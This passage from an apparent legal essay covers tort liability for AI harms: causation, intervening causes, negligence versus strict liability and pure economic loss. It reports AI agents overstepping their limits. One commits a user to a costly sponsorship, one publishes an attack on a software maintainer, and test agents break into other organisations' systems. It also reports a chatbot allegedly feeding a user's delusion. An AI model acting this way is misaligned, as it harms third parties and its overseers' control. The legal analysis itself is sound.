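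Under this principle, tort law sets no natural limit on liability for catastrophic harm. A developer that can foresee its coding agent destroying $0.2bn of data is also liable if the agent destroys $1tn of data, because the kind of harm is the same. The developer would have a better defence if the harm were of a different kind, for example if it had foreseen lost files and the agent instead opened the gates of a dam. Even then, the claimant could reply that the danger was the agent's carelessness with other people's computers, some of which control dams.

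### The directness rule in US statutes

US federal judges often apply a stricter test to claims under a statute. In *Holmes v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation et al* (1992), a body that protects the customers of brokerage firms sued one of the alleged conspirators in a stock market fraud under a federal racketeering law that awards three times the loss. It said the fraud had made two firms insolvent, forcing it to reimburse their customers. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because proximate cause under that law requires "some direct relation" between the conduct and the injury. The customers in question had never bought the manipulated shares and had lost money only because their brokers could not pay them.

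Their reasons were practical. A judge would have had to separate the losses caused by the fraud from those caused by the brokers' own bad decisions, then divide the tripled damages between the brokers and their customers. This work was unnecessary because the brokers, as the direct victims, could sue for themselves, and their trustees had already done so.

The Supreme Court's *Bank of Am. Corp. v. City of Miami* (2017) involved a longer chain. Miami accused two banks of giving Black and Latino borrowers worse mortgages, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. In Justice Clarence Thomas's summary of the city's account, the loans led to defaults, then to foreclosures, empty houses and lower property values, so the city collected less tax and spent more on police, firefighters and building inspectors. An appeals court had allowed the case because every link was foreseeable, but all eight justices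 who took part said foreseeability was not enough. The Court reasoned that housing affects so much of economic life that a breach of the Act can send "ripples of harm" in every direction, and that the general tendency in such cases is "not to go beyond the first step". The banks had warned that under a foreseeability test, restaurants and plumbers could sue for the business they lost when families moved away.

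The justices did not decide whether Miami's own losses were too remote, although Thomas and two colleagues would have held that they were. Lower courts have since disagreed with each other. In 2019 the same appeal court again allowed part of the claim, and Miami dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether to hear it a second time, as Courthouse News reported. Another appeal court dismissed all of the city's claims in a very similar California lawsuit, according to Justia's summary of *City of Oakland v. Wells Fargo & Co* (2021).

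*Smith & Wesson v Mexico* (2025) looked likely to settle more about how far liability reaches. Mexico sued American gun makers over the cost of cartel violence. The companies listed eight steps between their conduct and any crime in Mexico, according to a Congressional Research Service report. An appeal court ruled for Mexico, partly because it was foreseeable that the guns would reach the cartels. It added that some of Mexico's costs, such as extra policing, came directly from the smuggling rather than from injuries to individual victims.

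The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, but on a different ground. Federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that they had broken a law on gun sales, and it argued that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. The justices held that selling to all dealers on the same terms, while knowing that some of them break the law, isn't aiding and abetting. They found it unnecessary to consider proximate cause, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, and did not consider negligence, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). AI developers will probably cite the case, but it has little bearing on claims that a developer was itself careless.

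*Holmes* and *Miami* matter more for AI, because legislators may let victims sue under a new AI statute. Federal judges assume that Congress knows the common-law limits and means to keep them. If Congress wanted people harmed several steps down the chain of events to recover damages, it would have to say so clearly.

### The economics of leaving out remote harm

Guido Calabresi, the judge in *Zuchowicz*, had earlier been a law professor. In his 1975 essay *Concerning Cause and the Law of Torts*, he argued that the causal limits in tort serve the aims of accident law, such as reducing accidents cheaply. Shavell's *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability in the Law of Torts* (1980) then worked out how those limits affect care. To see the problem, add a second harm to the earlier formula. As well as the ordinary harm h, which has probability p(x), there is a remote harm H with probability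 q(x). The cost to society is

x + p(x)h + q(x)H

If courts exclude the remote harm from liability, the company ignores the last term. The effect on how much care it takes depends on how far extra spending would have reduced q(x).

Sometimes more care would not have reduced the risk at all. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram. The tram would have missed the tree if the driver had kept to the limit, but speeding did not make him any more likely to meet a falling tree. Holding the company liable for this accident would not make its drivers safer, so excluding it from liability saves the cost of a lawsuit without making them less careful.

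Leaving out a remote harm also does little to weaken the incentive to take care when one precaution prevents both the remote harm and the more direct one. In the earlier example, $1.5m of tests removes $5m of expected harm. If courts ignored a tenth of that harm as too remote, the tests would still save the developer $4.5m in expected liability, and it would still run them. But if courts ignored more than 70%, the tests would save less than they cost. In the update failure, a rule that ignored the 3 million other people would leave out $6bn of the $7.7bn of harm, or 78%. If courts ignored the same proportion in the earlier example, the tests would save the developer only $1.1m, and under strict liability it would skip them.

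Excluding remote harms from liability weakens incentives most when a precaution prevents only those harms. Suppose a developer's agent has a 1% chance each year of a failure like the update failure, and therefore a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $1tn of harm. That is $10m of expected harm a year. An emergency switch that stops every copy of the agent at once might halve it, saving $5m a year, but act too late to prevent the ordinary losses. If the switch costs $2m a year, it is worth having. But if courts treat the catastrophe as too remote, liability gives the developer no reason to install it, even if the developer could pay for the harm.

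The reasons in *Holmes* do not always apply either. Letting only the brokers sue makes sense if their claim already covers what the customers lost. In the update failure, the firms' lost profits do not include the $2,000 that each of the 3 million other people lost, so if only the firms can sue, the developer never pays for that $6bn. Miami was in a similar position, because a family that sues over a discriminatory loan does not recover the city's lost taxes.

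Liability is hardest to justify for harm that nobody could foresee, because a company cannot guard against a danger it has no way of knowing about. But a company that expects to pay for unforeseen harm has a reason to look for dangers that are not yet known. This argument for liability is strongest for new technologies, where research can still discover a good deal.

### Whether the rule is only policy under another name

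In his *Palsgraf* dissent, Judge Andrews wrote that courts stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about AI, warning that foreseeability is pliable and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay.

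An old New York case supports this suspicion. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866), a railway engine carelessly set fire to a woodshed, and the fire spread to a house 130 feet away. The court called the loss of the house too remote, though it was hardly surprising that the fire spread. The judges worried that a careless person might otherwise have to pay for a whole burning city, and they pointed out that homeowners could buy insurance. Most other American courts refused to follow the decision.

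Two British cases on burns show how much liability can depend on the way judges describe a danger. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid slid into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted and burned a worker nearby. He lost because the judges thought that a foreseeable splash and an unforeseeable eruption were different dangers. The *Hughes* judges could have treated a burning lamp and an exploding one as different dangers, and the *Doughty* judges could have called both dangers "burns from hot liquid".

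An AI developer could likewise argue that a coding agent losing one client's files is foreseeable, while 10,000 firms losing their files in the same minute is a different kind of event. *Kinsman* suggests that this argument should fail, because the number of victims concerns only the extent of the harm. But a judge who fears a ruinous award would find the argument easy to accept.

Policy alone does not explain the limit, because large awards do not consistently fail. The *Kinsman* defendants paid for a flood, and *Leech Brain* paid for a death that began with a small burn. The rule against holding the hunter liable for the broken toe does not depend on money, and it fits Weinrib's account of what judges ask. The most plausible view is that section 29 settles most cases by itself, and that policy decides the borderline ones through the choice of description. Federal judges applying the directness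 rule acknowledge the role of policy openly. In *Miami* they said that the limit partly depends on what is "administratively possible and convenient".

### The update failure under each test

The table assumes that the claimants have proved carelessness and factual cause, and it leaves aside the separate bar that many countries place on purely financial loss. Every row covers a claim against the developer except the last, where the firms sue the supplier they have a contract with.

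| Test | Firms' damaged data and equipment ($0.2bn) | Firms' lost profits ($1.5bn) | Other people's losses ($6bn) | The 8 provable deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct consequences (*Polemis*) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an unrelated cause contributed | Yes |
| Foreseeable kind of harm (*Wagon Mound*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseeable victim (*Palsgraf*) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the developer could expect hospitals to use the software |
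| Harm within the risk (section 29) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, on the same condition |
| German adequacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German protective purpose | Yes | Only if they follow from the damage | No | Yes |
| Directness (US statutes) | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Contract rule (*Hadley*), against the supplier | Yes | Yes, if stoppages were a likely result | No contract | No contract |

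The choice of test matters most for the $6bn and hardly affects the $0.2bn of physical damage. Liability for the deaths is uncertain under the directness rule because the patients died only after their hospitals lost a service. But unlike the customers in *Holmes*, the patients suffered an injury that the hospitals cannot sue for on their behalf.

None of the tests limits the amount of liability. If the failure grew into the $1tn catastrophe, with the same kinds of harm, the foreseeability test would make the developer liable for all of it. The directness rule might count only the firms' own losses. If those made up the same share as before, they would come to about $220bn, or 44 times what the developer could pay.

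### Risks that developers have described themselves

Large AI developers now publish reports on the dangers of their models. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's claim from April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and web browser". If such a model later broke into a bank's computers, its developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the possibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that warnings from AI companies and independent experts tend to make serious misuse legally foreseeable. The argument is at least as strong when the model malfunctions and no criminal is involved.

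California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer that lists such a risk has made it much harder to argue in a negligence case that the same harm was unforeseeable.

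A published warning is evidence only about the danger it describes. If a company warns that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, that warning is not evidence that lost billing records were foreseeable. But if the company reports that its coding agent sometimes ships changes without testing them, lost data is clearly foreseeable, and the claimant does not need to show that the company also warned how many firms might be affected.

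A defendant also gains little by arguing that the danger is very unlikely. Under *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, even a small risk counts when the precaution is cheap. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1tn of harm would justify an expensive precaution.

Foreseeability is also only one element of the claim. A developer that describes a danger and then takes reasonable precautions has not been careless. A claimant who must satisfy the directness rule gains little from a risk report, because foreseeability at every link in the chain was not enough in *Miami*.

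The effect on developers is more worrying. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that never looked for a danger has no report that a claimant could use against it. Keeping findings private protects a company less, because US claimants can usually obtain its internal documents during a lawsuit.

The law partly corrects for this, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. A claimant can therefore use a competitor's risk report or published research against a company that published nothing. Ignorance protects a developer from liability only for risks that nobody else has described, such as a fault peculiar to its own model, and outsiders are least able to find those risks.

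## When a user or the AI system itself comes between the developer and the harm

A developer that foresaw a harm can still argue that somebody else is to blame, for example because a criminal asked for the code or a customer switched off the safety checks. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause, or a superseding cause if it frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability.

### When a later act breaks the chain

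When someone else's act came between a defendant's mistake and the harm, judges once looked mainly at how bad that act was. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked into a street from a derailed tank car, and a man struck a match that ignited it. Witnesses disagreed about whether he was lighting a cigar or starting a fire on purpose. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway was liable if he had been careless but not if he had been malicious, reasoning that a company did not have to expect crimes.

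Modern courts ask whether the later act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a badly fenced work site in New York, where boiling enamel splashed over a worker. The contractor had to pay because a barrier is meant to keep cars out, whatever the reason they leave the road. The same rule can cover crimes. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers guarding young offenders on an English island went to bed, and the boys took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the damaged yacht's owners a duty of care, since a boat was the obvious way off the island.

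Under section 19 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third)*, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Section 34 then applies section 29's harm-within-the-risk test to the resulting damage. If a hotel clerk gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and he steals her jewellery, the hotel is liable. If he has measles and infects her, it probably isn't, because the risk of infection isn't what made handing over the key careless.

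A judge can also end a case early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's example of car dealers, who need not check that their customers have driving licences, even though some will obviously drive badly.

### A criminal uses the model

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay, because teaching people to program is not careless. The legal position changes if a developer knows that its model writes working ransomware on request and releases it without safeguards. The release is then careless because it risks ransomware attacks, so a criminal's choice to carry one out does not break the chain of causation.

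Attackers often can't be found or can't pay, so it matters how a court divides the damages. Suppose an attack costs a clinic $10m, and a jury puts 80% of the blame on the attacker and 20% on the developer. Under the Institute's rules, a developer that failed to guard against a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing also owes the wrongdoer's share, so it would owe the full $10m. In some states, each wrongdoer owes only its own share, so the developer would owe $2m and the clinic would bear the rest if the attacker didn't pay.

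People have begun to sue over what chatbot users did to them or their relatives. In December 2025 First County Bank, acting for a dead woman's estate, sued OpenAI in California. The bank alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her psychotic son's delusion that she was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her that users had made with its chatbot, Grok.

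In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him forced a car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability because it had encouraged the race. A chatbot that feeds a user's delusion is in a similar position, which would help a victim suing the chatbot's developer. The claim would be weaker if the chatbot had merely detected the danger without reporting it, because the law rarely requires anyone to control another adult. The main exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman. That exception rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and it isn't clear that a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users.

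The best-known early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, but a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the boy's suicide was a superseding cause. Ramakrishnan expects claimants in such extreme cases to find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. A murdered woman's estate has one advantage over a user's family, because she never agreed to the chatbot's terms of service.

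### A deployer changes the model

A deployer's mistakes are usually careless, and carelessness rarely breaks the chain of causation, but courts have been more willing to excuse manufacturers when a customer alters a product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the owner of a plastic-moulding machine cut a hole in its safety gate, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for the design. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn about the danger of removing a safety device.

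Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to a university that takes a copy of a developer's model, adapts it carelessly to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient. He would hold only the university liable, unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. He compares the developer to a manufacturer of sound parts that other companies build into defective machines. Courts often protect such manufacturers because they can't insure against every use of a part. The comparison is less convincing when the model stays on the developer's own computers, because the developer can then watch how customers use it and decide which safety checks they may switch off.

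Suppose the agent in the update failure had a setting that let it ship updates without human review, and the supplier turned it on. A jury might put 60% of the blame on the developer for offering the setting and 40% on the supplier. The supplier would then owe $80m of the $200m in damaged data and equipment. If it could pay only $50m, the harmed firms would lose the other $30m in a state where each wrongdoer owes only its own share. In a state where each wrongdoer is liable for the whole, the developer would have to pay that $30m as well.

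Some legislators would settle these points in advance. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, each would be liable for all of it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also makes a company that substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer. Under the directive, the original manufacturer of a defective product can't reduce what it owes a victim because someone else contributed to the harm.

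### Strangers alter open weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to ignore its safety instructions and post the altered copy. The company has no contract with these people and can't recall the copies, so a court mainly has to decide whether the company should have released the weights.

Ramakrishnan thinks victims should plausibly have a claim if the company released a model without any safeguards. He is much less sure when the company built safeguards and a stranger removed them, because such claims could make open release too expensive. *Robinson* supports his doubt, but the parallel is imperfect because few factory owners cut holes in safety gates, whereas people routinely strip the safeguards from open models. A developer therefore cannot treat them as lasting protection, and a court should ask whether the release would have been reasonable if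 the safeguards were certain to come off. Releasing a model that translates recipes obviously would be, but only an extraordinary benefit would justify releasing one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Whether a developer is liable for a user's attack also depends on what other models are available. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can find flaws in software, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers. A developer could also argue that it was not the factual cause of the harm, because the attacker would have used a rival's model anyway.

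### An agent acts outside its instructions

Yao describes an agent whose user, Sebastian Heyneman, asked it to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He refused to pay that sum but still paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In another case, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and its operator hadn't read the post beforehand.

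Nobody chose these acts, so a developer or user might call the agent itself the intervening cause. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. This is also the right result under section 34. If releasing or using an agent was careless because it tends to exceed its instructions, the company can't be excused when the agent does exceed them.

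AB 316 does not settle which company pays or whether the victim must prove fault. Lawyers have looked for answers in older rules about harm caused by people or things acting on someone else's behalf.

| Analogy | Who pays | What the victim must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The developer, as seller | A defect | Agents that the developer never sold |
| Employee | The company or person the agent works for | A wrong done as part of the job | Acts unrelated to the task |
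| Animal | The keeper | A wild species, or a dangerous tendency the keeper knew about | Deciding who keeps the agent |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whoever carries on the activity | High risk despite reasonable care, and an uncommon activity | AI is in common use |

The employee analogy fits the update failure well, since the agent was doing its job badly and the supplier would be liable as its employer. It fits less well when an agent departs from its task. English judges have held since *Joel v Morison* (1834) that an employer isn't liable while a servant is on "a frolic of his own". Ramakrishnan gives the example of an agent that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation while shopping for party supplies. Yao also compares such behaviour to a frolic, and looks to strict product liability for a remedy against the developer.

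It is also hard to say when an agent has been careless. Ramakrishnan points out that if nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing its errors with theirs means comparing the model with itself. He also describes a suicidal user who confides in one of a company's chatbots and a week later asks another for dangerous information. The second chatbot had no information about the first conversation, so it wasn't careless, but the company could have linked the two.

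Animal law avoids this problem because liability depends on what the keeper knew. The keeper of a tiger is liable for its attacks however strong the cage is, and in many places a dog's owner is liable without proof of carelessness only if he knew the dog was dangerous. A developer's published report that its agent sometimes deletes files without permission would be good evidence of a known tendency. But a breeder who has sold a dog is not its keeper, so the analogy would cover a developer that runs the agent on its own computers, and probably not one that has handed over a copy.

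Courts are unlikely to treat releasing a model as an abnormally dangerous activity. They have refused to extend that category to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, and the *Restatement* excludes activities in common use. The category fits better when the developer itself tests a model's hacking abilities, because few companies do this and the developer controls the test.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

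Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but change how victims prove it. A victim usually sees what the agent did but does not know what the developer did wrong. Courts faced this problem in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), where a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not say who had let it fall, but the judges thought barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

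Under his proposal, a victim who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could go to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. The victim would still have to prove the malfunction caused her injury.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction, and they give different results for the update failure. If a malfunction means behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong in a human, an honest coding mistake does not qualify. If it means a breach of clear safety expectations, the mistake probably does, since people expect hospital software not to stop hospitals from working. If it means a departure by the model from its developer's own intentions, the answer may depend on whether the developer told the agent to test its updates. That last definition rewards developers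 for vague instructions, unless courts also count the intentions a reasonable developer would have had, as he proposes.

He would also widen the duty of care to require developers to guard against releasing agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, even when the victim suffers only financial or emotional harm. Without that change, a shopper defrauded by a badly built sales agent may have no claim in negligence.

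### Negligence or strict liability

Gabriel Weil bases his case for strict liability on the harms that remain even when a developer has taken all the care a court could require. There may be many such harms, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, and under a negligence rule the victims bear them. Ramakrishnan, however, fears that strict liability would make developers hold back useful functions.

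Suppose a medical chatbot earns its developer $20m a year and causes $40m of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability the developer withdraws it, while under negligence the developer keeps it on the market. If patients gain another $100m that they don't pay for, withdrawal costs society $80m. If they gain only $5m, keeping the chatbot costs society $15m. So the better rule depends on how much patients gain without paying, which courts can't easily measure.

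Weil, like Shavell, would charge developers for all the harm and subsidize the benefits they aren't paid for. Ramakrishnan's best argument is his reply that a general subsidy does not change what a model does in a particular conversation. If the developer pays whenever someone misuses information about safe doses, it saves money by making the model refuse to give that information, however large the subsidy. Only a subsidy for particular answers would remove that incentive, and it would need more expertise than any government is likely to have.

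This argument is strong for information that people can misuse, but much weaker for agents that act outside their instructions. Nobody benefits when an agent wipes a stranger's database, so society loses little by discouraging that behaviour. Strict liability for it might still lead a developer to withdraw a useful agent, but the same is true of lorries with unreliable brakes. Ramakrishnan partly accepts the distinction. He regards a clear malfunction as strong evidence of negligence and is open to strict product liability for it.

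The remaining dispute is about malfunctions that happen despite reasonable care. Ramakrishnan still objects to strict liability when the harm exceeds a company's assets, because a developer facing certain ruin gains nothing from making a disaster smaller, whereas under negligence good precautions might save it. Weil would address this problem with punitive damages in smaller cases. When a developer can afford to pay for the harm, Weil has the better case, since the developer chose to take the risk and can spread the cost across its customers.

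Ramakrishnan also says negligence has the advantage of making claimants find out what went wrong inside the company. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. But he doesn't think this advantage justifies making it harder for victims to win, because the hope of punitive damages already gives them a reason to investigate.

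### Agents that entered other companies' systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that, by early November, no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused widespread deaths or more than $1bn of damage. The typical loss in such cases is the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the systems.

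Product liability fits these facts badly, because Hugging Face had not bought the agents and OpenAI was using them internally. *Dorset Yacht* is a much closer precedent. A company that tests an agent is responsible for keeping it inside the test, just as the officers were responsible for keeping the boys on the island. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, would have limited the officers' duty to people whose property lay near the place of escape. That limit is little use for software, since every computer on the internet is about equally close.

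The consequences so far have been largely political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face incident (reported in JawaPos, *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI*, 2026). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to report incidents immediately and put right any harm. Its statement followed another disclosure by Anthropic and did not specify any penalty (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

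### Relying on existing law

The Trump administration presents liability as its alternative to new safety rules. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Bessent told a House committee in September that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. His accusation that the companies were asking for an exemption was only partly fair. Anthropic's chief executive had just requested a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, not immunity for harm, but OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability.

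Lawyers doubt that existing law can do this much. Eastland reports that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. Responsibility is also hard to divide because both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her that it is unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

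Offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, generally require someone to enter a computer or cause damage intentionally, and a developer may not have intended what its AI agent did. The Act also bars private suits over the negligent design of software. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, but negligence claims belong to the victims, who normally sue under state law. The department would need a federal statute that the company had broken.

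### Three bills in Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would fill part of that gap. MeriTalk reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to install reasonable safeguards, which is close to a negligence test. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking, and courts would probably have to decide what it means for software to be reckless. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

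The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, takes a product liability approach. Its grounds of liability include defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects that existed when the system was deployed (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The timing requirement in the last ground helps a developer whose customer introduced the fault after deployment.

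Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which she released on 7 October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The three bills would apply differently to the update failure. The Hawley–Murphy bill would offer little, because the agent had permission to update the clients' software and hacked nobody. The AI LEAD Act would help if the court found a defect in the agent, but a developer could blame the supplier for turning off human review. The CLAIM Act is aimed at people like the hospital patients and the 3 million others, who never chose the agent or the supplier. As of mid-October, however, Congress had not passed any federal AI law and was out of session until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic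 proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

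## Financial losses without injury or property damage

The update failure cost 3 million people $2,000 each. In England, Germany and most of the United States, almost none of them could recover that money, even if the developer was careless and should have foreseen their losses. Their loss is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. If a delivery robot runs over a courier's foot and he loses a week's wages, he can claim them from whoever carelessly caused the accident. If the robot instead breaks down and blocks the only road to his depot, he may lose the same wages, but he usually has no claim.

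### The bar and the reasons for it

Before Cardozo's judgment in *Ultramares*, which dealt with a careless statement, the US Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim over a careless act in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dock company damaged a steamship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for about two weeks. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that damaging someone's property does not make a person liable to everyone who had a contract with the owner.

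*Louisiana v. M/V Testbank* (1985) had many more claimants. Two ships collided in a channel near New Orleans and spilled a toxic wood preservative. The authorities closed the channel for nearly three weeks and suspended fishing across about 400 square miles. Shipping companies, marinas, seafood dealers, restaurants and bait shops sued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected their claims because the spill had not damaged anything they owned. Judge Patrick Higginbotham argued that under any looser test, judges would have to guess in each case how far liability extended. Judge John Minor Wisdom, dissenting, would have let people recover foreseeable losses that differed from those of the general public.

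In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's digger cut a power cable, and a steelworks lost electricity for over 14 hours. The metal in its furnace lost £368 of its value, and the company lost the £400 profit it would have made on that metal. It also lost £1,767 of profit on four more batches that it had no power to melt. The English Court of Appeal awarded the first two sums, which resulted from damage to the metal, but refused the third, which did not result from any property damage. Lord Denning thought that people generally put up with power cuts, and that it was better to spread many small losses across the community than to put them all on one contractor.

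California's highest court reaffirmed the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas escaped from a storage site near Los Angeles for almost four months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses that lost their customers sued on behalf of everyone doing business within five miles. The court unanimously rejected the claim, finding no workable line between businesses that should recover and those that should not.

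These courts worried mainly about endless liability to too many claimants. That worry does not explain every case, since only one firm had chartered the ship in *Robins* and the power cut in *Spartan Steel* harmed a known steelworks. New Jersey's highest court therefore allowed a claim in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), where a chemical leak at a rail yard had forced an airline to leave its terminal for twelve hours. The airline could claim its lost business because it belonged to an identifiable group that the railway should have had in mind. Few other states have followed this approach.

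The bar also has an exception for special relationships. As Ramakrishnan explains, a claimant can recover if she had a contract with the defendant, or if the defendant invited her to rely on it. A company whose chatbot offers tax advice to its customers might well owe them a duty of care over that advice. The exception is unlikely to help the 3 million other people in the update failure, because they had no dealings with the developer.

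### French and German law

French law has no general bar on recovering these losses. Under article 1240 of the Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage to another must repair it, and the article does not list protected interests. In a 1970 case much like *Spartan Steel*, a bulldozer broke a gas main, and France's highest civil court upheld an award to a factory for its lost production. French judges limit claims by requiring that the loss be certain and result directly from the fault.

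Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects only listed interests, which include property but not purely financial interests. When diggers cut power cables, German courts have denied compensation to factories that merely stopped work. But in 1964 the Federal Court of Justice awarded compensation to a poultry farmer whose eggs spoiled in an incubator, because the eggs were his property.

France has had its rule since 1804, which is weak evidence that judges elsewhere exaggerate the danger of endless claims. The evidence is weak because a French judge who fears a flood of claims can reject them by calling the losses indirect, without admitting that policy is the reason.

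### Whether one person's loss is another's gain

William Bishop's *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982) defends, on economic grounds, the bar on recovering such losses. Suppose a faulty update closes a café for a day, and it loses $1,000 of profit. Its customers go to the café next door, which earns an extra $900, so society loses only $100. If the developer had to pay the café $1,000, it would spend up to $1,000 to prevent a $100 harm. Under Shavell's theory, damages should equal the harm to society, so damages of zero would be closer to the right amount than damages of $1,000.

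This argument depends on how much of the loss is offset by other people's gains. If those gains equaled half of the $6bn, the net loss would be $3bn, and charging nothing would be as inaccurate as charging the full $6bn. Barring recovery is more accurate than full liability only if the gains exceed half the loss.

Even then, the rule can lead developers to take too little care. In the earlier example, a rule that ignored 78% of the losses led the developer to skip $1.5m of tests that would have prevented $5m of expected harm. If gains elsewhere offset half of the ignored losses, the tests would still prevent about $3m of real harm. Skipping them would be right only if the gains offset about 90% of the ignored losses.

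Rivals' gains are unlikely to fully offset the losses when software fails everywhere at once. Bishop's example depends on a rival next door with spare capacity, but the neighbouring café may use the same payment system. Some losses have no matching gain. If a cleaner can't get into a building for a day, she loses her wages and the building stays dirty. The argument therefore fits one broken bridge or closed street much better than 10,000 firms failing together. Even when a neighbour does gain, the café owner still bears her own loss.

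Higginbotham's point about insurance is more useful here, because a business can insure against its own interruption and knows better than any software company how much a lost day would cost. But cleaners and freelancers are much less likely than shipping companies to have cover for lost income.

### Lost income after an oil spill

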